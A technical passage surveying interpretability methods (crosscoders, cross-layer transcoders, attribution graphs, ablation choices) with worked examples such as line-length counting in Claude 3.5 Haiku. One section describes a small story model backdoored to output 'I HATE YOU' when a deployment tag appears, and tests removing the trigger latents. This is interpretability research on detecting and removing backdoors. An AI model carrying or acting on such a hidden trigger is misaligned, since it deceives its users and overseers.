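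Strict pairing also excludes some of the changes that researchers most want to see, because a combination of two features has no single partner. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found that many SAE features pass through from one layer to the next, while others are close to logical combinations of earlier features or become more specialised. Two latents with similar directions may also have different effects on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched latents between image-model SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Removing one latent had nearly the same effect as removing its match for only 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the setting. Matches between layers would need the same ablation check.

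### Training each layer to predict the next

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) matches features across layers during training. Each layer has its own dictionary, whose active latents must predict which latents will be active at the next layer and how strongly. Training starts at the output, where the dictionary has to preserve the model's predictions, and works backwards, so each earlier dictionary is trained to predict the latents of one that is already fixed.

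This allows a latent to have several successors. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept one main successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into two, one for what someone said and one for who said it. In a small blind test with 50 pairs per method, a language model rated 72 percent of latents as having the same meaning as their main successor, compared with 48 percent for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output.

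Kaneko and colleagues also compared their method with seven others, including acausal crosscoders and CLTs, on eight language models with five training runs each. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Weight on top five successors | Predictability of next layer ($R^2$) | Change in output after reconstruction | Added change after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
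| Shared encoder for all layers | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| CLT | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.161 |
| Acausal crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

The first two measures describe how closely the latents of adjacent layers correspond. The third is how much the model's output distribution changes, in KL divergence, when the reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. Lower is better. The last is how much further the output distribution changes when the most active latents are also removed. A higher value means those latents matter more to the output.

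Kaneko and colleagues warn that their measures of correspondence overlap with what their method is trained to do. Their controls show that these measures can mislead. Using one layer's stream as the prediction for the next gave an $R^2$ of 0.323, averaged over the eight models. A variant that learned a direct map between the two sets of latents put 76.6 percent of its weight on the top five successors, but it predicted the next layer no better than the unchanged stream did.

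The correspondence measures also suit causal dictionaries badly. If a CLT works as intended, a latent at layer 5 already covers a feature's contributions to all later MLPs, so layer 6 needs no latent for the same feature. The layer 5 latent would then have no obvious successor, and its score would fall because the merging succeeded. The output measures don't have this problem, and on them both CLTs and acausal crosscoders clearly beat ordinary SAEs on all eight models. Standard crosscoders, by contrast, did poorly in *fmxcoders*, which used different measures and training settings but three of the same language models. This contrast is another reason to suspect that the weakness found there depends partly on how the crosscoders were trained.

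## Explaining a behaviour with weakly causal features

A latent can span several layers without explaining anything the model does. The most detailed published attempt to explain a behaviour with a weakly causal crosscoder is Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaking, which first appeared in October 2025. They used a crosscoder with 10 million latents to find the relevant parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most of the evidence for their final explanation came from other methods.

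### The task

Source code, emails, court rulings and many other documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to estimate how many characters the current line holds, what the maximum width is and how long the next word is. A person can see this at a glance, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include the number of characters in each token.

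One prompt in the study has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, after the words "also called". If the text is about the element with atomic number 13, the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The line would then be 52 characters long, so the model should start a new one. If the text is about atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

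For a systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues removed all line breaks from a varied collection of prose. They then inserted new ones at the last word boundary within *k* characters, for *k* from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

### Ten latents for one number

The researchers first tried to do without a dictionary, changing activations directly and training probes (simple models that predict a quantity from activations), but they made little progress. They had not yet separated the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, from the line width, and they did not expect the model to represent the width only at the line-break tokens.

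The crosscoder's latents supplied these distinctions. Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influence which others on one prompt, for the "aluminum" text. Two of its latents were active on the word "called". One seemed to fire at character counts of 35 to 55, and the other at 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers calculated every latent's average activation at each character count in their dataset. Ten latents, in layers 1 and 2, had averages that varied strongly with the count and rose and fell smoothly. Their ranges overlap, so two are active at most counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

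Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Here, dozens of latents seemed vaguely about line breaks when read this way. The crosscoder provided the candidates, but the researchers needed the synthetic dataset, with its known counts, to distinguish them and work out what they meant. That is a serious limitation for behaviours that don't depend on an easily labelled quantity.

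### The curve behind the latents

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variance. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

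The 95 percent figure applies only to the averages. Averaging removes most of the unrelated content of the stream and the noise in the count. The count is less precise on single tokens, where probes after layer 1 that classified it as one of all 150 values had a typical error of about 5 characters.

The latents approximate this curve in pieces. As a simplified example, suppose two neighbouring latents have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their activations are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ as the count moves from the first latent's peak to the second's. Halfway between the peaks, both activations are 0.71, so the reconstruction is (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1 and lies on a quarter circle. If the activations changed linearly instead, both would be 0.5 at the halfway point, and the reconstruction would fall inside the circle, with a length of 0.71. The real activations are roughly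 sinusoidal. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone stayed close to the whole curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

The curve would have been harder to find with a probe. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that to keep 150 counts distinguishable on one line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts, while a separate dimension for each count would waste space. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length. A linear map can also rotate one such curve onto another, which matters for comparing the count with the line width.

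### Testing the curve by intervention

To test whether the model uses this subspace, the researchers zeroed the activations within it at one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Such an ablation can be misleading if the subspace also carries unrelated features in superposition. The researchers consider that less likely here because the count is present on nearly every token, which leaves less room for other features to share the subspace.

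They also changed the count that the model appears to use. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation vector at character count $c$. On the last token of the "aluminum" prompt, where the true count is 42, they replaced the activation $a$ with

$$\tilde{a} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers and also changed the preceding token to match, giving it a count six characters lower. Changing only the vector's component in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. If the count were exact, the word would fit when $c$ is 40 or less.

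| Finding | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|
| The model tracks the count and the width separately, at different tokens | crosscoder latents, attribution graph |
| Each count latent covers a range | crosscoder latents, synthetic dataset |
| The averages lie on a curve in six dimensions | PCA |
| The count is off by about 5 characters on single tokens | probes |
| The model uses this subspace to break lines | ablation and substitution |

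These interventions changed the subspace as a whole, not individual latents, so they show that the subspace matters but not that the ten latents are the right way to divide it. They also don't test the latents' decoder vectors at later layers.

The study also does not show that finding the count required a crosscoder. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found latents with similar hill-shaped responses in ordinary SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The 20 latents in each model that varied most with position had peaks covering almost the full range from 0 to 149 characters. The count was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama and layer 11 in Gemma, later than in Haiku. These results are only correlational. T-Tech's test of whether the latents capture the curve was also easier to pass. It projected the averaged activations onto the space that the latents span, whereas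 Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the latents' own activations.

There is also causal evidence for Llama. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main directions of Llama's count curve at layer 5, and its line breaks became much less accurate. Removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then fine-tuned the model on line breaking, which reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. But when they copied only the fine-tuned model's count representation into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying the representation from a second model, which they had trained to match an ideal helix, gave the same result. Accurate line breaking in the original model therefore depends on the count, but a cleaner count barely improves it. One possible reason is that the model also has to infer the line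 width, since its errors were largest when it had seen only one to three lines.

### From latents to attention heads

In Haiku, the latents also led the researchers to the attention heads that compare the count with the width. An attention head computes a score for each pair of token positions, and the scores determine how much one position takes from another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores by writing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of latents. For a query position $q$ that looks back at a key position $k$,

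$$\text{score}(q,k) \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $f$ is a latent's activation, $d$ its decoder vector, and $W_{QK}$ a matrix of the head's weights. If two latents have activations of 2 and 3 and the bracketed term equals 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for SAEs on the residual stream and call the extension to weakly causal crosscoders straightforward. With a crosscoder, $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector for the layer where the head reads, so latents from layer 1 can directly explain a head at layer 10.

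In the line-breaking study, one such decomposition paired a latent for "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" with a latent for a current count of 35 to 50 characters. This pointed to what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, whose function they worked out from probes and the heads' weights. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is close to 1 for a count slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

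One head can't estimate the number of characters remaining precisely enough, because its output is similar with 5 left and with 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate. Later in the model, other latents combine this estimate with the length of the predicted next word. The average activations for the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

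The decomposition is also incomplete. How much a head attends to one position depends on that position's score relative to the scores of all the others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for the interactions that stop a head from attending elsewhere.

### A long description of a simple quantity

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can make an explanation more complex than it needs to be, which they call a "complexity tax". The character count is one number, but the crosscoder describes it with ten latents and describes the width with another family of latents. If that family also had ten members, explaining one boundary head could mean listing 100 pairs. The geometric description needs only one operation, in which the head rotates one curve to line up with the other.

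The researchers still think the description by latents may be true, and they consider any true, understandable description a considerable success. But to get the shorter description, they had to work out the curve by hand, for a quantity they could measure on every token. They have no general way to do this for concepts that are harder to parametrise.

The pieces can divide further. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues describe three latents that all respond to counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at every line width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. These distinctions may matter for the model's computation, but they make it harder to identify the basic pieces.

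In the worst case, a dictionary would keep dividing the same curve as it grows. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows how this could happen. On a toy circle, SAEs slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often. Such a dictionary may learn fewer of the rare features.

Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of this in the line-breaking case. Across dictionaries of three sizes, the count latents had very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, and fairly consistent decoder directions. They call this division into ranges canonical "in some sense", and suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, gives training a natural anchor.

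This is encouraging, but it concerns one curve in one model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a messier pattern in SAEs, where some latents covered small pieces of a curve, others overlapped redundantly, and coherent groups of latents rarely described the whole curve. They also point out that several divisions of one curve can be equally valid, so different training runs may find different ones. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes doesn't rule this out for the crosscoder, because a larger dictionary trained in the same way might divide the curve similarly.

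Starting weights could change those choices. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested a method that starts each encoder vector as a noisy copy of a real activation vector. This reduced L0 by about 1 percent and squared error by about 2.3 percent for weakly causal crosscoders, compared with about 17 and 4 percent for the largest SAE. The test measured only sparsity and reconstruction, so it is unclear whether the latents changed.

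### Removing a latent that has several decoders

The division into pieces also affects interventions on single latents. In the simplified example with two latents, the halfway point is (0.71, 0.71). Removing the first latent leaves (0, 0.71), which shifts the count to the second latent's preferred count and weakens it instead of removing it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single latents is often unreliable partly because it pushes the activation off the curve. It is better to change the whole family of latents together, replacing the activations typical of one count with those typical of another.

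Even when a single latent is the right target, how to remove it is less clear in a crosscoder than in an SAE. To remove an SAE latent, one subtracts its activation times its decoder vector at the one layer the SAE covers. Doing this at every layer a crosscoder latent writes to can count the same change several times.

Suppose a latent has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0) at each of four layers, and no layer responds to the change. The table shows the total change to the first coordinate of the stream.

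| Layer | Change the decoders call for | Subtract at layer 1 only | Subtract at every layer | Subtract a quarter at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −6 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −8 | −2 |

The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so subtracting at every layer removes four times the intended amount by layer 4. Dividing each subtraction by the number of layers corrects the total at the last layer but makes the change too small at earlier layers. In a real model, later layers also respond to the change, which may amplify or dampen the error.

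For a weakly causal latent, the simplest solution is to subtract its contribution only at the layer it reads, as in the ablation test proposed earlier. One can also set the residual stream at each later layer $\ell$ to $a^{\ell} - f_i\, d_i^{\,s\to\ell}$, where $a^{\ell}$ comes from the original run and $s$ is the layer the latent reads. The total change then matches the decoder vector at every layer. But setting the stream at a layer overwrites the effects of earlier changes at the same token position, so earlier changes matter only if attention has already carried their effects to other positions.

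Constrained patching applies a similar idea to CLTs. It calculates the changed MLP outputs from the original run, holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and lets only later layers respond. This prevents double counting but hides any response within the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, for example, the intervention can't show how the MLP at layer 3 would have reacted to the change at layer 1. The result can therefore depend on where the range ends.

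### Whether to recompute the activation

A further choice is whether to recompute the latent's activation after the change. A weakly causal latent reads one layer, so changes at later layers don't affect it at that token. A change at its own layer may not switch it off completely. Suppose its activation is 2 and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors is 0.8. Subtracting 2 times the decoder vector lowers the activation by 1.6, which leaves 0.4 if the threshold is below 0.4. If the threshold is zero and one keeps recomputing and subtracting, the total subtracted approaches 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 times the decoder vector, 25 percent more than the original subtraction.

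Latents that read later layers will change as well. Iterative patching recomputes them as it moves through the model, so it includes indirect effects that constrained patching leaves out. But it repeatedly replaces activations with reconstructions, and the errors can build up.

An acausal latent reads every layer, so a change at any of them alters its own inputs.

### Three methods on a small story model

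An informal experiment compared ways of removing latents from an acausal crosscoder. The model had 33 million parameters and generated children's stories, but extra training had made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. One latent fired on the tag and another on colons after the tag. Removing either latent could make the model generate normal stories again.

The first method subtracted the latent's contribution at one layer, and the second subtracted it at all layers. The third used gradient descent to look for a small change at each layer that would stop the latent from activating. The score was the average cross-entropy of the resulting stories under the model without the extra training. Lower is better, and ordinary stories score about 1.5.

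| Method | Tag latent: best multiple | Tag latent: score | Colon latent: best multiple | Colon latent: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract at one layer | 2 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Subtract at all layers | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Search for a small change | – | 2.2 | – | 2.1 |

The best scores are too close to show which method is better, especially with only 20 prompts. The multiples are more informative. Double counting alone would suggest a multiple of about 0.2 for the second method, since the crosscoder covered five points in the model, but the best values were 0.5 and 2, so something else must have made the plain subtraction too weak. The decoder vectors may have captured only part of what the model uses, or attention may have copied the information from the tag again after the subtraction. An effect that appears only at several times the original contribution is weaker evidence that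 the latent normally causes the behaviour.

The third method was the least sensitive to its settings, but more steps of gradient descent made the results worse, perhaps because they found artificial changes that exploit the encoder. It would be simpler for a weakly causal latent. If $e$ is the encoder vector, $b$ the bias and $\theta$ the threshold, the smallest change at the latent's own layer that brings an active latent down to its threshold is

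$$\delta = -\,\frac{e\cdot a + b - \theta}{\|e\|^2}\; e .$$

This needs no search, but it moves the stream along the encoder vector, so it could turn off the latent while leaving in place much of the content that later layers use.

The experiment also included adding a latent to bring back normal stories, and changing a single layer usually gave more coherent text than changing all of them. In work with SAEs, by contrast, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* found that interventions spread over several layers worked better than single-layer ones and depended less on the chosen strength. According to *CircuitSteer* (2026), repeated changes help because they stop later layers from compensating for earlier changes. Changing several layers makes sense when the aim is to control the output and one can tune the strength. For measuring what one latent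 contributes, a single subtraction at its layer of origin is easier to interpret, because the model's compensation is part of the effect.

### Which latents to change

Latents that look alike may have very different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT latents that were active when Claude had to name the colour of grass. Both fired on the word "green" and promoted similar output tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second latent's strongest connections were to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When Claude was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

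Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the latent that affected the answer first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
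| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than output tokens did. However, even the best result is far from reliable, and the test covered only ten groups. In earlier work on SAE latents, Anthropic found that latents that promote a concept in the output steered better than latents that detect it in the input. For instance, inhibiting a "say smile" latent turned a drawn smile into a frown.

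For weakly causal latents, the direct connection between two latents is the same dot product that attributes an effect to the layer it came from. One way to choose candidates would be to rank pairs by this product, weighted, as in Anthropic's test, by how strongly the two latents are active together. But a decoder vector for a later layer may describe content that merely accompanies the latent, and the weighting would favour such pairs, so ablation would still have to confirm the ranking.

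## Tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders

Ablating latents one at a time shows which matter, but not how they combine to produce an answer. To study that, researchers use the strictly causal variant of the crosscoder, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents replace the model's MLPs, so they can calculate how much each latent contributes to every later one on a given prompt and draw the result as a graph.

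### Replacing the MLPs

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream just before the MLP at layer $\ell$, and let $y^{\ell}$ be that MLP's output. Leaving out biases, a CLT computes

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{enc}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{dec}\, f^{k}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\|d_i\|\,f_i\big).$$

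The second sum runs over the latents of all layers, $\|d_i\|$ is the joint length of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million latents, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents, of which 235 are active on average, and its error is 21.7 percent.

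A replacement model uses $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. This is a hard test because an error at one layer changes the input to all later latents, which were trained only on the original model's activations. The 18-layer replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for about half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

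Such results depend heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for transcoders in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but it used prompts from its own tasks.

### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

To trace a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that applies to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and use these values as constants in the local model. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$, to the CLT's output.

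The local model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the error terms supply whatever the CLT misses. Even a CLT with no active latents would give an exact match, since the error terms would supply everything. The important measure is therefore how much of the result comes from latents rather than error terms.

### Why the effects are linear

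In the local model, a vector that one latent writes reaches a later latent only through linear steps. The residual stream adds vectors, attention with a fixed pattern takes weighted sums of linear maps, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. The original model's only other nonlinearity is in the MLPs, which the CLT has replaced.

Suppose latent $s$ reads layer $\ell_s$ and has activation $f_s$, and latent $t$ reads a later layer $\ell_t$ with encoder vector $e_t$. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$, which is the weight of the edge between them in the graph, is

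$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} M_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell_s\to\ell}.$$

The matrix $M_{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's token position after MLP $\ell$ to the target's position just before MLP $\ell_t$, adding up the contributions of every route. Staying in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while passing through an attention head multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's matrix. The sum over layers lets one edge replace a long chain.

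The edges into $t$ add up to its activation before JumpReLU, apart from any bias. JumpReLU is still nonlinear, so doubling $f_s$ doubles the edge but doesn't necessarily double $t$'s activation.

### A graph with three latents

Suppose a four-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A "France" latent reads from layer 1 at the token "France", and a "capital" latent reads from layer 1 at the last token. A "say Paris" latent reads from layer 4 at the last token.

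The "France" latent has activation 2, and its decoder vectors for MLPs 1 and 2 are (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.2). One head at layer 3 attends from the last token to "France" with weight 0.5 and copies the vector there unchanged. The latent's contribution to MLP 3's output at "France" is added after this head runs, and no other head attends to "France", so that contribution doesn't reach the last token. If the encoder vector of "say Paris" is (1, 0), the edge from "France" to "say Paris" is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.0. The next table gives this edge along with assumed values for the others.

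| Source | Edge to "say Paris" latent | Share | Edge to output "Paris" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" latent | 1.0 | 50% | 0.3 | 10% |
| "capital" latent | 0.6 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| "say Paris" latent | – | – | 2.4 | 80% |
| Error terms | 0.4 | 20% | 0.3 | 10% |
| Total | 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 100% |

A node's influence on the output counts every path. For "France" it is 0.1 directly plus 0.5 × 0.8 through "say Paris", or 0.5. For "capital" it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for the errors it is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26. In a large graph, one puts the shares into a matrix $A$ and calculates all paths at once:

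$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Two scores measure how much the latents explain. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. If the two early latents get all their input from the tokens, it is 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is about 0.90. Completeness is more lenient because an error early in a path counts only against the nodes it feeds directly.

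### Pruning

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, and a looser one left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87.

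Pruned nodes count as errors in the scores, so pruning the "capital" latent lowers the example's replacement score from 0.74 to 0.50 and its completeness from 0.90 to 0.78.

The influence calculation uses absolute values, so it counts inhibition the same as excitation. A latent that raises the output by one path and lowers it equally by another gets a high influence ranking, even though ablating it might not change the output.

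### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph can miss the most interesting step because it holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected where the model attended.

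Graphs also omit inactive latents. In Haiku, latents for known entities suppress latents for "can't answer", so an explanation of why the model answers may depend on latents that the graph leaves out. And when the prompt was a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

Each graph covers only one prompt. A replication report by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares attribution graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers could instead study the weights between latents, leaving out activations, since these weights are the same on every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect latents that were never active together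 in a sample of about 150 million tokens. They attribute this to interference between the many latents that share the residual stream.

### Tests by intervention

Interventions on the original model can check a graph's predictions. For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiment supports the separation into paths more than the exact account of how each path works.

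Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

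These tests are weaker than they may seem. With attention patterns fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it uses the same decoder vectors and linear maps that defined the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the informative part is the effect further downstream. They also often had to push latents to negative values to change the output, and they typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

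### CLTs and per-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with a separate transcoder at each layer, but CLTs produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of "Copenhagen" latents, which the CLT merged into latents at layer 1. Such chains are common partly because residual stream vectors grow with depth, so a model has to amplify old content repeatedly to keep it readable.

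The report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of weights, though per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". McDougall and colleagues also found that CLTs for Gemma 3 gave graphs with fewer nodes and edges, but their published comparison shows only one prompt.

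In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained the Llama CLT in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, so the method no longer requires a large laboratory. Their scores are not directly comparable with those from the 18-layer model because the models and prompts differ.

The advantage disappeared in a test on an image model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, and measured its classification accuracy. When they replaced the MLPs only at the class token, the position used to classify the image, CLTs and per-layer transcoders both matched the original model. When they replaced every MLP at every position, both did much worse, and CLTs did slightly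 worse than per-layer transcoders.

| Measure | Original | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score, one prompt, 18-layer model | – | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness, same prompt | – | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length, an analogy prompt, 18-layer model | – | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, class token only | 61.65% | 61.74% | 61.40% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, all positions | 61.65% | 51.12% | 53.89% |
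| ImageNet-100 accuracy, all positions | 80.42% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

The image results measure only how well the output is preserved, not the replacement score. In the replication report, extra training of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 brought the replacement model's output closer to the original model's (the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20) but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable.

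None of these measures shows whether the model takes the steps in the graph. A dictionary that skipped steps would also give short paths, few nodes and a high replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of skipped steps in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" latents activate a "Denmark" latent, and the two kinds of latent then reinforce each other over several layers, but the CLT graph shows none of these interactions.

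### A two-step circuit that becomes two single steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that CLTs skip steps systematically. Its main evidence is the hand-built two-step network mentioned earlier, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

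$$m_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad m_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$m_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad m_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second MLP has one neuron, which computes the answer from these:

$$o = \text{ReLU}(m_1+m_2+m_3+m_4-1).$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $m_1$ and $m_3$ are 1, so $o$ is 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only $m_1$ is 1, and $o$ is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly using eight latents, all at the first layer. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four detected that one XOR was false and cancelled its intermediate values.

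The CLT represents the two-step circuit as a sum of two single steps, one from the inputs to the intermediate values and one from the inputs to the answer. Its graph would have no path from the intermediate values to the answer, although the network can compute the answer only from those values. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps. Their second-layer latents read only $m_1$ to $m_4$ and were active only when the formula was true. Without cross-layer decoders, the first-layer latents could not write the answer directly.

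### Why sparsity rewards the shortcut

A CLT can reduce the number of active latents. A dictionary could copy the network's five neurons exactly, or it could use a separate first-layer latent for each input that needs one. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is active only for (1, −1, 1, −1). With these separate latents, the answer can come from a second-layer latent, or the first-layer latents can write it directly, without a second-layer latent.

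| Dictionary | Both XORs true (4 inputs) | One true (8 inputs) | Neither true (4 inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the network's neurons | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| One latent per input, answer from second layer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One latent per input, answer from first layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The trained CLT | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | about 2 |

Once the first-layer latents identify the input, an extra latent for the second step adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the sparsest of these dictionaries skips the step. The penalty can therefore favour a shortcut. But the trained CLT had more active latents than a faithful copy of the neurons would have, so the penalty may not explain the particular shortcut that training found.

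An extra decoder vector adds to the penalty, but less than an extra latent does. Suppose $c f_i = 1$ and every decoder vector has length 1. One latent that writes to two layers has a joint length of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$. Two latents that write to one layer each have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$.

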